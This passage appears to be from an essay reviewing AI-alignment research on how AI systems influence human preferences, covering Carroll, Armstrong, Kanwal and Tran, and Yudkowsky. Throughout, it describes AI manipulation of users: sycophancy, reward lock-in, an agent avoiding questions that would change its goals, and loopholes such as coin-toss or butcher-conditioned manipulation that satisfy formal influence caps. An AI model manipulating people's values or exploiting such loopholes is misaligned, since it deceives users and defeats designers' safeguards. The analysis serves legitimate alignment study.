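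Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward in that annotators rate a chatbot's answer after reading it. By then, an answer that flatters them or hides a mistake has already influenced them. This creates an incentive to influence annotators, and Carroll and colleagues see sycophancy as consistent with it. They also admit that the comparison with final reward is somewhat stretched, since it treats each fragment of text as a step that may shift the reader's preferences. Whether the chatbot influences its later users in the same way depends on how its training generalises.

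The incentive is more direct in a system that learns from each user's own preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which such a system gradually makes its own objectives part of what its users want.

### Scoring everything by the person at the start

Initial reward is appealing because the AI would seem to have no reason to change a person's preferences if the changed preferences never affect its score. Developers come close to it when they learn a reward function from people and then train an AI to maximise that fixed function over long interactions. Inverse reinforcement learning also fits, if giving the demonstrations doesn't change the person.

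One problem with initial reward is that it protects whatever values the person starts with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the best policy by this measure is to keep showing him conspiracy content and, if he recovers, to convert him again over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. It is worse than the lag that Tomašev and colleagues modelled, because here the AI never catches up. Relearning his preferences every month may not help, since an AI that has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist all month will learn that he still wants the content.

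An AI can also lock in people's preferences by keeping experiences from them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping someone in a cooking game where each dish takes three onions and one plate. The player cares about the score but enjoys some tasks more than others, and she comes to enjoy whatever she does. At first she likes only delivering plates. A robot that maximises initial reward would stop her from picking up an onion, even when doing so would raise the score, because she might come to like onions and then deliver fewer plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block the plates until she turned to onions, because someone who likes onions has three enjoyable deliveries per dish instead of one.

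An AI that maximizes initial reward, which scores outcomes by the preferences a person starts with, can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. Scored by his original preferences, the best policy is to make him a poet and then keep encouraging him to remain one. His change of heart is a side effect of the life he wanted, and the assistant gets no reward for causing it. As a poet, Derek scores each step at −10, but the best policy would be the same however low that score was, because initial reward ignores his new preferences.

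Derek asked for poetry knowing it might make him unhappy, so respect for his wishes may justify the assistant in helping him start. It is much harder to justify pushing him to continue for the rest of his life after he has tried poetry and wants to stop.

The researchers make the mechanism more explicit with another example, which they admit is less plausible. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than his target. To get him to drink two, the AI makes him anxious about dehydration, so that he raises his target to three. The result scores 0 under his original preferences, which it satisfies perfectly, but −5 under his anxious ones.

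### Looking only one step ahead

Influence often lowers reward at first and raises it later, so a designer might train the AI to consider only the next step. Such a myopic AI leaves natural Bob alone, since showing him the content would immediately lose 100. Most recommender systems in use when Carroll and colleagues wrote were nominally myopic. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also resembles myopic training if a step is a whole reply instead of a fragment of text.

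But a myopic AI would keep showing the content to a Bob who was already converted. It also has no reason to avoid influence that brings an immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, wins a click now but erodes the user's trust later, and an AI that looks only one step ahead doesn't take that loss into account. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon can remove the incentive for clickbait, but it may also encourage strategies that take time to work, such as making users addicted. No single length of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

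AI companionship may be a newer case of the same problem. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) notes that developers typically tune models on preferences collected in single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking AI is most appealing. Features people like in a first conversation may not benefit them over a year.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's system picked each video by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. It chose one video at a time, but the length of a session also depends on later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers repeatedly retrain such a system's predictions on the sessions it produces, each round tends to improve on the last. They say that with accurate predictions and a stable audience, the system ends up with the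 policy a long-term planner would have chosen. In practice, predictions are imperfect and audiences change, so it is unclear how close real systems come to that policy.

### Choosing one version of the person

With privileged reward, the designer picks one reward function, R(θ*), and uses it throughout. Nothing is wrong with this objective if the designer picks well. It resembles methods that try to correct for people's biases before inferring what they want. It also resembles coherent extrapolated volition, which would use the values of an idealised version of humanity.

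Developers may also be using a privileged reward function without having chosen it. When they pool ratings from many annotators in many moods, they get a fixed mixture that may not match any actual person's views. Carroll and colleagues think such a mixture is unlikely to balance people's conflicting selves correctly by accident.

*Position* (2026) makes the choice deliberately and argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations rather than their flaws. It considers the objection that companies depend on pleasing users, who may prefer a system that indulges them. It replies that even if training on users' preferences is commercially viable, the resulting systems may not be, because more sycophancy and less trust could eventually create pressure for something better. This reply is about commercial viability and doesn't settle which of a person's wants are aspirations, or what happens when an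 AI maximises one. Derek's wish to be a poet is clearly an aspiration, but an assistant designed to prioritise it will still make him miserable.

### The same numbers with a different story

Most people feel sure that the AI should side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues test this by changing the story but keeping the mathematics the same. Diana is tired and on the sofa, scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired and won't want it.

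Diana's case has the same states, actions, transitions and scores as Bob's, but this time many people would side with the version of her that the AI's influence produces. Others would call the nudge paternalistic, and Carroll and colleagues don't insist on either answer. If natural Bob and energised Diana are the right judges, any objective that uses only the model's formal structure will get one of the cases wrong, because it must treat them alike. The same is true of an AI that meets both people, as a general-purpose assistant might.

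This is the most important argument in the paper for anyone who hopes to detect genuine change with a formula, because it rules out every formula that uses only the parts of this model. For example, one test suggested earlier was whether an AI with the opposite aim could have produced the opposite conviction. The transition function gives the same answer for Bob and Diana, since the AI can produce either state in both of them.

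One objection is that the model leaves out facts that distinguish the cases, such as that conspiracy content is mostly false and that exercise does make people feel better. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on this omission. They reply that designers will rarely be able to represent everything relevant or elicit it from people as scores, so an AI could plausibly learn the same numbers in two situations that call for opposite treatment. This seems right about present methods, but a richer model could record whether the content was true, whether the person could have stopped, and who gained from the change. Facts like these distinguish Mara's arguments from the company's influence, though someone would still have to decide which of them matter and how much.

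In Carroll and colleagues' model, people score what the AI does but can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. They mention an extension that would allow this, which would let the model express some meta-values. Natural Bob could give a very low score to becoming a conspiracy theorist through his news feed, while tired Diana could admit that she is usually glad when someone gets her off the sofa. That would distinguish the two cases in a way many people would accept. But converted Bob may have meta-values too, and may be grateful to the feed for showing him what he now believes is the truth, so the designer would again have to choose between natural Bob and converted Bob.

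### Other targets than satisfaction

Some researchers conclude that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal. Kanwal and Tran, who build on Carroll's model, want developers to regulate how an AI influences the development of people's preferences. They propose that this development should be coherent, well grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection, and that it should leave her empowered when the future is uncertain. Their proposal rightly judges how preferences develop as well as whether they are satisfied in the end, but it faces the same difficulties as the philosophical tests.

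Another alternative, proposed in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), is to align an AI with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and to have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's without deciding which of their selves is the true one. People hire personal trainers to push them when they don't feel like exercising, but nobody uses a news feed in order to become a conspiracy theorist. The proposal is less helpful in Mara's case. Her assistant's role is to plan meals and order groceries, which clearly excludes secretly working for a meat-substitute company but doesn't settle whether the assistant should mention what it knows about slaughterhouses when she asks for a recipe.

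## Rules that discount or limit the AI's own influence

The cases of Bob and Diana show how hard it is to write a formula for which changes in a person's values are good. Some researchers have tried to do without one. If Mara came to think she should give up meat, their AI would discount whatever it contributed to the change, have nothing to gain from contributing, or keep its contribution small. It wouldn't judge whether she is right or whether she came to that view in a good way.

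### Comparing with an AI that does nothing

Measuring an AI's influence requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI can always do nothing, and their baseline is how the person's reward function would develop if the AI always did nothing. Since chance plays a part, the baseline is a range of possible courses, each with a probability. An AI influences the person if its policy changes any of these probabilities, so preventing a change of mind counts as influence, just as causing one does.

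The objective they call *natural-shifts reward* uses this baseline to decide whose scores count. Each step is scored by the person as she would have been at that time without the AI:

the sum over t of Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(θ, t)

Suppose Mara would have a 30% chance of being a vegetarian next spring without the assistant's influence. Next spring's menus then get 30% of their score from how well they suit a vegetarian Mara and 70% from how well they suit a meat-eating one. The assistant can't change these weights by persuading or manipulating her.

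Natural-shifts reward works better than initial reward if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him. An AI optimizing initial reward would keep him one forever. Without the AI, Bob would recover after one step, so under natural-shifts reward his preferences as a conspiracy theorist are used to evaluate only the first step. The AI shows him conspiracy content once and then stops, even though he still wants more.

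Derek fares no better under this objective than before. Without the AI, he would never become a poet and never stop wanting to be one, so every step is scored by that desire. The AI therefore makes him a poet, and he stays miserable. Diana stays on the sofa because that is where she would be without her AI trainer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that an AI following this objective gives up on helping people become better than they would have been anyway.

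The baseline also gives odd results for Mara's histories. It discounts the flattery and the company's influence because both came through the assistant. It also discounts the arguments if the assistant supplied them, unless she would have found them elsewhere. It counts both the farm and the injury, since they would have happened anyway. If the company had misled her through magazine articles instead of her assistant, the resulting change would count as part of her natural course, which includes any change this particular AI didn't cause.

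*Constrained real-time reward* forbids the AI from influencing people's reward functions. The AI maximises the scores people give at each moment, but it may use only policies that leave every possible course of their reward functions exactly as likely as if it did nothing. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it also rules out most useful behaviour. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the best permitted policy is to do nothing. Mara's assistant couldn't give her the best case on each side, even if she asked for it, because a good answer might change the odds that she gives up meat.

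The constraint is strict, but it has a loophole. It fixes how likely Mara is to become a vegetarian, but not the circumstances in which she does. Suppose she has a 30% chance of becoming one if left alone, and her butcher has an unrelated 30% chance of closing. The assistant could turn her against meat if the butcher closes and keep her eating it if he stays open. Her overall chance of becoming a vegetarian would still be 30%, so the assistant would obey the constraint, but it would decide what she values in both cases.

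Carroll and colleagues also propose *ParetoUD*, which permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where EU_θ(π) is the total score that the person in state θ would be expected to give the policy π. The AI must choose a policy that passes this test, and one that can't be improved for one version of the person without either making it worse for another or failing the test.

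An assistant that finds the same groceries at a lower price would probably pass, since Mara likes saving money whether or not she eats meat. Cooking lessons might pass even if they changed her tastes, as long as she would be glad of them whatever her tastes became.

Under this rule, Bob's AI can't act. Natural Bob gives inaction a total of 30 over three steps, and showing him conspiracy content even once would lower that to −80, so he vetoes it, however much converted Bob would enjoy it. Diana's case has the same numbers, so her tired self vetoes every nudge to exercise. Inaction always passes because it can't score worse than itself, and when a person's possible selves disagree enough, no other policy passes. Kanwal and Tran expect this to happen often in practice. Carroll and colleagues reply that if a system can do nothing that is unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps reconsider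 building it. That is sensible advice for Bob's news feed, but less so for Diana's trainer, which many people would happily pay for.

ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of a person that could result from any policy open to the AI, including versions that will never exist. If the assistant could turn Mara into someone who hated bargains, it couldn't look for cheaper groceries, because that hypothetical Mara would object. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more persuasive, because the AI could then turn her into more kinds of people, each with a veto.

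### Making the AI indifferent to changes in its goals

A designer can also change what the AI stands to gain. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the need for this with an example. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right, but it has already worked out that the answer would be "cake".

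If the agent asks, it will value only cakes, bake one, and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will keep giving each goal half the weight, cause three deaths, and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it doesn't ask. The agent can predict the answer, but its goals don't change until it hears the answer.

Armstrong's remedy is a principle called *conservation of expected ethics*. If an agent can predict how its values will change, it should already have changed them. More exactly, for any action a and any fact h,

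E(P(C(u) | h, a)) = P(C(u) | h)

where C(u) means that u is the correct utility function. The agent can still learn a great deal by asking a question, but it can't expect the answer to move its values in a particular direction.

The condition has to hold given any fact h because an agent could otherwise exploit combinations of facts and values. Suppose an agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to make, but will make three of the easier one and only one of the other. If it hears that the harder option is right, its expected score falls from 1.5 to 1, so it will avoid hearing this. The probability that cake is right is still one half on average, so a rule that checked only this average would miss the problem.

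Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this condition, and offers a cruder solution called *value-change indifference*. When an agent that maximises u receives a signal to maximise v instead, its score becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. The agent loses what it expects to earn under its new goal and gains what it would have expected to earn under its old one. To make the second amount well defined, Armstrong imagines a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal permanently.

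In the earlier example of Mara's menus, the best vegetarian menu scored 10 and the best meat menu scored 6. An assistant that currently plans meat menus would expect 10 − 10 + 6 = 6 after switching, the same as if it didn't switch, so it gains nothing by pushing her either way. Adding 10 to every meat score, which previously reversed the direction of the assistant's push, now makes both totals 16. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues only u until the switch and only v afterwards, without trying to cause or prevent the switch.

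This indifference causes two problems. The agent will sacrifice anything it is about to value for a tiny gain now, so on the day before Mara gives up meat, her assistant might spend her food budget for the year on discounted beef. The agent also has no reason to protect the mechanism through which people update its goals, and might create other agents without that mechanism.

The assistant can still change people as a side effect. If its current goal is to cut Mara's grocery bill, and a frightening story about meat would do that this week, it will tell her the story. She may then become a vegetarian, even though the assistant gains nothing from that.

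Armstrong wants the agent to resist illegitimate attempts to change its values, so he makes it indifferent only to the kinds of update its programmers have chosen to accept. The programmers still have to decide whether to accept an update from someone like Mara if a company has misled her.

### Learning that the AI can't steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given everything the agent has done and observed.

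They call a process *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference to the reward function it will learn on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose. In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where h is the agent's complete history and μ is a possible environment. Each environment comes with its own fixed probabilities for the reward functions, and the agent's history only helps it work out which environment it is in.

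The main example is a child choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, so the child does better if the answer is "banker". The table shows how the process changes with the child's beliefs about its parents.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
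|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so loses 1 point under either goal, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1. But asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career, because it avoids that loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

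They also trained simple agents on a grid where money lay in one direction and a stethoscope in another. One agent's model of the world implied that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided them and went for the money, much like the agent that wouldn't ask about cake. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, because that measure still gave the banker's goal half the weight, but −0.1 by the doctor's goal alone.

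An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse its goal without changing which side it plays. Either way, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse its goal, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Mara's assistant did something similar when it made her a vegetarian only if her butcher closed. In both cases, the overall probability of each goal stays the same, but the agent controls which goal goes with which circumstances.

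Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under some fixed policy. In their example, an AI that has to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time can write one itself. If it has to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody turned the AI on, forging the contents is pointless, because a forgery is no evidence of what people would otherwise have written.

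For Mara, the equivalent is what she would have come to value if nobody had turned on her assistant. This is the inaction baseline again, so it also discounts changes in her values that came from arguments she asked for, and counts those caused by her head injury.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Their approach therefore requires designers to settle much in advance, perhaps including what "asking" and "parent" mean. That is a serious drawback for an AI that should keep up as people change their minds.

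Even a perfectly uninfluenceable process protects what the AI learns only from the AI's own influence, not from other people's. If a bank had bribed both parents last week, the child would learn the bank's preference, even though it still couldn't influence their answer. The process also doesn't limit what the AI does to people in pursuit of the goal it has learned. One reader of the paper imagined an AI whose reward function is fixed in advance as the amount its teacher smiles. The AI can't influence the choice of reward function, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling.

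### Capping the influence

Kanwal and Tran would limit an AI's influence instead of trying to eliminate it. In their framework, called Constructive Alignment, an AI tries to increase its estimate of a person's well-being subject to five constraints, which they describe as meta-preferences:

- *Inner coherence.* The conflict between the person's momentary wants, practical goals, commitments and values, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
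- *Reflective endorsement.* When she looks back at the end of the period, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, compared with alternatives that were readily available.
- *Bounded influence.* The AI must not move her preferences too far from a baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity.* The factual beliefs that shape her preferences must not be expected to become less accurate.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should favour keeping her options open.

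Epistemic integrity is the most helpful of these constraints in Mara's case. The flattery gave her an inflated idea of her own moral depth, and her view of meat came from that idea. The company's articles were all true, but they may have left her with a false picture of how most farms treat animals. The constraint covers only factual errors, so the assistant can apply it without deciding whether eating meat is wrong. But the assistant needs to know a good deal about farms and about what Mara believes.

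Reflective endorsement relies on the person's approval after the change, and the AI may have shaped that approval. A test of inner coherence could even favour a manipulated change over a genuine one. Mara probably feels more inner conflict during months of arguing with a friend who hunts than during months of praise, so a strict limit on conflict would count against the arguments but not the flattery.

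The bounded-influence constraint comes closest to a direct cap on manipulation. It compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each time t, the gap between them is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where θₜ is the person's preference state, E is the expected value, and d is a measure of distance. The gap must never exceed a maximum δ, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must not exceed a budget B. The formula doesn't refer to how the AI produced the change, so a good argument and a clever lie use up the same budget if they move her equally far.

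A more basic problem is that the formula averages over possible outcomes before measuring the distance. Suppose Mara's attitude to meat lies on a scale from −1, where she would never give it up, to +1, where she would never touch it. Without the assistant, she would stay at 0. The assistant tosses a coin, then manipulates her to +1 if it lands heads and to −1 if it lands tails. Her expected position is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as the baseline. The gap is zero at every step, so the assistant complies even if both limits are set to zero.

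The same thing could happen across a population. If a platform drives half its users to one extreme and half to the other, their average view may not move.

Kanwal and Tran suggest other distance measures for cases where a person's preferences are represented as probabilities of choosing each option. These measures don't help if the preferences are still averaged before the distance is measured. A Mara who always picks meat and a Mara who never does average out to someone who picks it half the time, which may be exactly what the baseline Mara does.

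One fix is to compare the full distribution of outcomes under each policy instead of the averages. In the coin-toss case, Mara ends up 1 unit from where she would have been whichever way the coin lands, so a suitable measure would give a gap of 1. This comparison still wouldn't detect the influence of the assistant that waits for the butcher to close, because that assistant leaves the probabilities of the outcomes unchanged. Detecting it would require comparing each possible Mara with what she would otherwise have become in the same circumstances, which nobody can observe directly.

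The cap on each step has a different problem. Kanwal and Tran introduce it as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far the person is from the baseline at each moment. Suppose the maximum δ is 0.2. An assistant that moves Mara by a gentle 0.1 a week breaks the limit in the third week, when she is 0.3 from the baseline. One that swings her from +0.2 to −0.2 in a single week never breaks it, although it has moved her four times as fast. If preferences are numbers, and m and b are the expected states under the AI's policy and the baseline, a real speed limit would be

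|(mₜ − mₜ₋₁) − (bₜ − bₜ₋₁)| ≤ δ

Both limits could be useful. A cap on distance stops a patient manipulator, and a limit on speed gives people time to notice and resist a change.

The overall budget also penalises lasting changes heavily, because it adds up the gap at every step. If each step is a day and the budget is 5, a permanent shift of 0.1 uses it up in 50 days. A shift of 1 that lasts a single day uses only a fifth of the budget, even though it could change how someone votes if that day is an election. The cap on distance can rule out the larger shift, but the smaller one still eventually exceeds the budget, even if Mara's values shifted because she learned something true and has cared about it ever since.

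All these calculations depend on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran allow baselines other than inaction. For an educational AI, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline, so an AI that inspires as much love of mathematics as a good tutor would count as having no influence. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences would otherwise develop in harmful ways, such as through addiction. This flexibility makes the cap more sensible but less neutral, because a designer choosing the tutor has to decide which influences on a student are good. The main attraction of these rules was that they avoided such judgements.

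### Whether a baseline exists

An AI engineer who has written at length about changing human values doubts that there is any meaningful baseline to choose. Anything significant that an advanced AI does will affect people, and the AI will have a lot of choice about how. People and AI then form a single system in which each keeps changing the other. Even chess programs, which are far simpler, have changed how people think about chess. The engineer compares an AI that follows human values to a car that steers by a weathervane on its own bonnet, where the car's movement helps determine which way the vane points.

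The baseline could be what people would value if they had never built AI, or what they would value if AI systems carefully avoided affecting anyone's values. Both worlds are hypothetical, so nobody can survey the people in them. Assuming that AI was never built also changes the values the baseline is supposed to reveal, because a humanity that chose to ban AI would presumably be more cautious than ours. The engineer thinks the second baseline is probably impossible to define, and that attempts to define it would leave the AI a lot of freedom to pick the answer.

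The engineer considers several substitutes. An AI could use the well-documented values people held just before superhuman AI arrived. But people in the 2020s have given little thought to uploading minds or redesigning the human genome, so their opinions would become less useful as such things became possible. Using the values of hunter-gatherers, whose way of life humans evolved for, would make this problem worse. It also wouldn't produce a single answer, because hunter-gatherer cultures differ widely.

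An AI could also follow the average of people's values over a long period. One objection is that this only delays the problem. If values drift at a steady rate, a fifty-year average will lag about twenty-five years behind them but eventually drift just as far. Like any slow update, it would also slow down good changes as well as bad ones.

Stopping the drift requires something that pulls values back towards a fixed point. A designer could penalise the AI for moving too far from the values of the 2020s, but this would give permanent authority to a generation with many prejudices. Averaging the values of everyone who has ever lived would be less arrogant but would give more weight to older prejudices.

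The engineer tentatively suggests that AI should follow people's current values, except those produced by psychological damage or deception, and use evolved human instincts to break ties. This may help with extreme cases, such as people engineered to enjoy servitude, but it hardly helps with Mara's, because humans evolved both to eat meat and to feel sympathy for animals.

The best reply to the engineer is that researchers can measure an AI's influence by comparing the system with a realistic alternative and leaving the rest of the world as it is, so they don't need a world without AI. Salvi and colleagues did this in their e-book experiment, as did Teng and colleagues in their study of moral ratings. Carroll and colleagues defend the inaction baseline as a tool for analysis and note that researchers have tried to approximate it for real systems. They add that designers should be more cautious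 about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

This reply works better for caps than for natural-shifts reward. To enforce a cap, a developer needs to know how much difference its system makes, which an experiment can estimate for a group of users. Natural-shifts reward requires knowing much more, because the AI has to serve the values a particular person would have had without it, possibly decades from now. The engineer's objection seems to rule out using the baseline this way over long periods.

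Comparing systems with one another also misses any influence they share. If every assistant flatters its users, one that flatters them to the usual degree will appear to have no influence. Researchers could look for this by following people who rarely use AI, but there are fewer of them every year. These people probably also had different values to begin with, and they still live among neighbours, journalists and politicians who use AI every day.

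## Using extrapolated values as the judge of change

Another proposal uses a better-informed version of Mara as the judge, instead of comparing her with the person she would have become without her assistant. On this view, her new opinion of meat is genuine if she would approve of it after learning more and thinking longer.

Philosophers have long used similar ideas to define what is good for someone. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire them. Mill held, roughly, that if a person knows two options well and prefers one for its own sake, that one is better for her. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the best-known version in AI alignment as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

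### The diamond in the box

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond to box A. She could also let him open the empty box, so that he chooses more carefully next time.

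This case is easy because Fred with one more fact is almost the same man. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is how to program a superintelligence. He would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Today's Fred might not recognise any of the men he could become. Some of his present wishes still apply, though. He doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

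Yudkowsky's full proposal is that the AI should act on what humanity would wish under these conditions:

- *Knew more.* This covers the diamond.
- *Thought faster.* A man plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* People have traits they would remove if they could.
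- *Had grown up farther together.* People often improve one another, so the AI shouldn't imagine each of them growing wise alone in a padded cell.
- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* If the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave their options open.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* The AI acts on what people's extrapolated wishes have in common, and merging billions of them is a problem in its own right.
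- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* People's own wishes decide which of their desires the AI takes into account.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

The condition about the people we wish we were goes furthest beyond the diamond example. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and invented the justification. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually realise such beings are a myth, but his wish to stop hating will grow stronger. If he hated less, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

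This depends on Fred's wish to hate less. Another man might spare his enemy out of pity, despise himself for it and wish he were harsher, and the same condition would then count against his pity. This leaves open whether wishes about wishes deserve so much authority.

### How far to trust a distant self

Yudkowsky offers rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when she would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her now. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

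Yudkowsky argues that people helping a friend should extrapolate only a short distance from what the friend wants now, because people predict each other badly and like to meddle. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks the helper should accept that. He allows a superintelligence to extrapolate further because it needs different precautions. An assistant that orders groceries seems more like the human helper than the superintelligence. In a later article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky also warns that the proposal is too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a smarter-than-human AI.

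Even a superintelligence should accept a distant self's veto more readily than its command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this wouldn't justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. A veto leaves many more futures open than a command, which pushes everyone into a narrow range.

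By this rule, a distant Mara's horror at some method of persuasion would be reason enough for her assistant not to use it, but the distant Mara's enthusiasm for vegetarianism would not justify converting the present one. However, the rule works only if vetoes are narrow. Someone could phrase a ban on meat as a veto, and it would exclude most of what she used to eat.

Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky partly withdraws the rule. He had come to see extrapolated volition as a first procedure, used mainly to find out what people would want in its place. They might choose a constitution, a legislature or something that involves no extrapolation at all. Rules that make large changes hard to approve could leave people stuck with the programmers' first attempt. The programmers don't have to get everything right, but their procedure has to work well enough to find a better one.

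Yudkowsky also considers letting one person look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to go ahead. This could stop a disaster, but it could also stop moral progress. An abolitionist from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been glad that slavery had ended but recoiled at interracial marriage.

### Which changes count as progress

In the later article, Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built a superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, the AI would have pursued glorious deaths in battle. Telling it to adopt whatever people valued a thousand years later wouldn't have been safe either, because the AI would influence what they came to value. Even without its influence, people might have accidentally turned themselves into blissful idiots while tinkering with their brains. The Greeks would have needed a way to tell which changes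 were improvements. Yudkowsky suggests counting changes as improvements if they would come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

This test for genuine change separates several of Mara's histories. The change that came from arguments passes easily, but the blow to the head taught her nothing. She gained real knowledge on the farm, though the AI would have to add what she would learn on other farms. If she understood how much she had wanted the assistant's praise, she might drop the view that grew out of that desire. The company taught her true facts but withheld others, so the AI would check whether her view survives learning the rest.

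A view that Mara acquired badly can also pass the test. If she would oppose eating meat when well informed, her conviction passes even if a company or an accident produced it. Her assistant could then act on the conviction and still condemn what the company did.

But the assistant has to decide which version of Mara's values to extrapolate. If it starts with Mara after the accident, her altered emotions help determine what a better-informed Mara would think. If it starts with Mara before the change, it may reject values that no amount of information would have given her, such as a parent's love for a particular child.

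Extrapolation could even justify manipulation. *Position* points out that extrapolation's only standard is what people would want. If idealised people endorsed some well-meant deception, an AI following their volition would deceive. *Position* would instead make honesty a fixed constraint that no extrapolated wish can override. That protects people better, but it means that developers have settled one value without checking it against anyone's extrapolated values.

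### Two methods that approve of themselves

The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" leaves the choice of method to people's own meta-values, so someone who thinks the programmers have the wrong idea of wisdom can have her own idea count. But an AI needs some method to find out what she would wish.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the made-up word "flongy". Nobody can work out how a person would define "flongy" if she were flongier, because making her flongier requires the definition. The AI has to start with improvements it can already apply, such as more knowledge and faster thinking. It can then work out how the improved person would define wisdom, make her wiser in that sense, and repeat.

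Suppose Mara's family has slaughtered a pig every winter for generations, and the AI could start with either of two methods for extrapolating her values. The first, *trust your own reflection*, keeps only the values she could defend to herself after long study. The second, *trust your tradition*, corrects her judgement by the teachings of the people who raised her. The AI applies each method and asks the resulting version of Mara what she thinks.

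| Method | Her view of the winter slaughter | The method she recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Trust your own reflection | It is wrong | Reflection, because tradition would have left her mistaken about animals |
| Trust your tradition | It is right, if the family does it with care | Tradition, because one person's reasoning easily goes astray |

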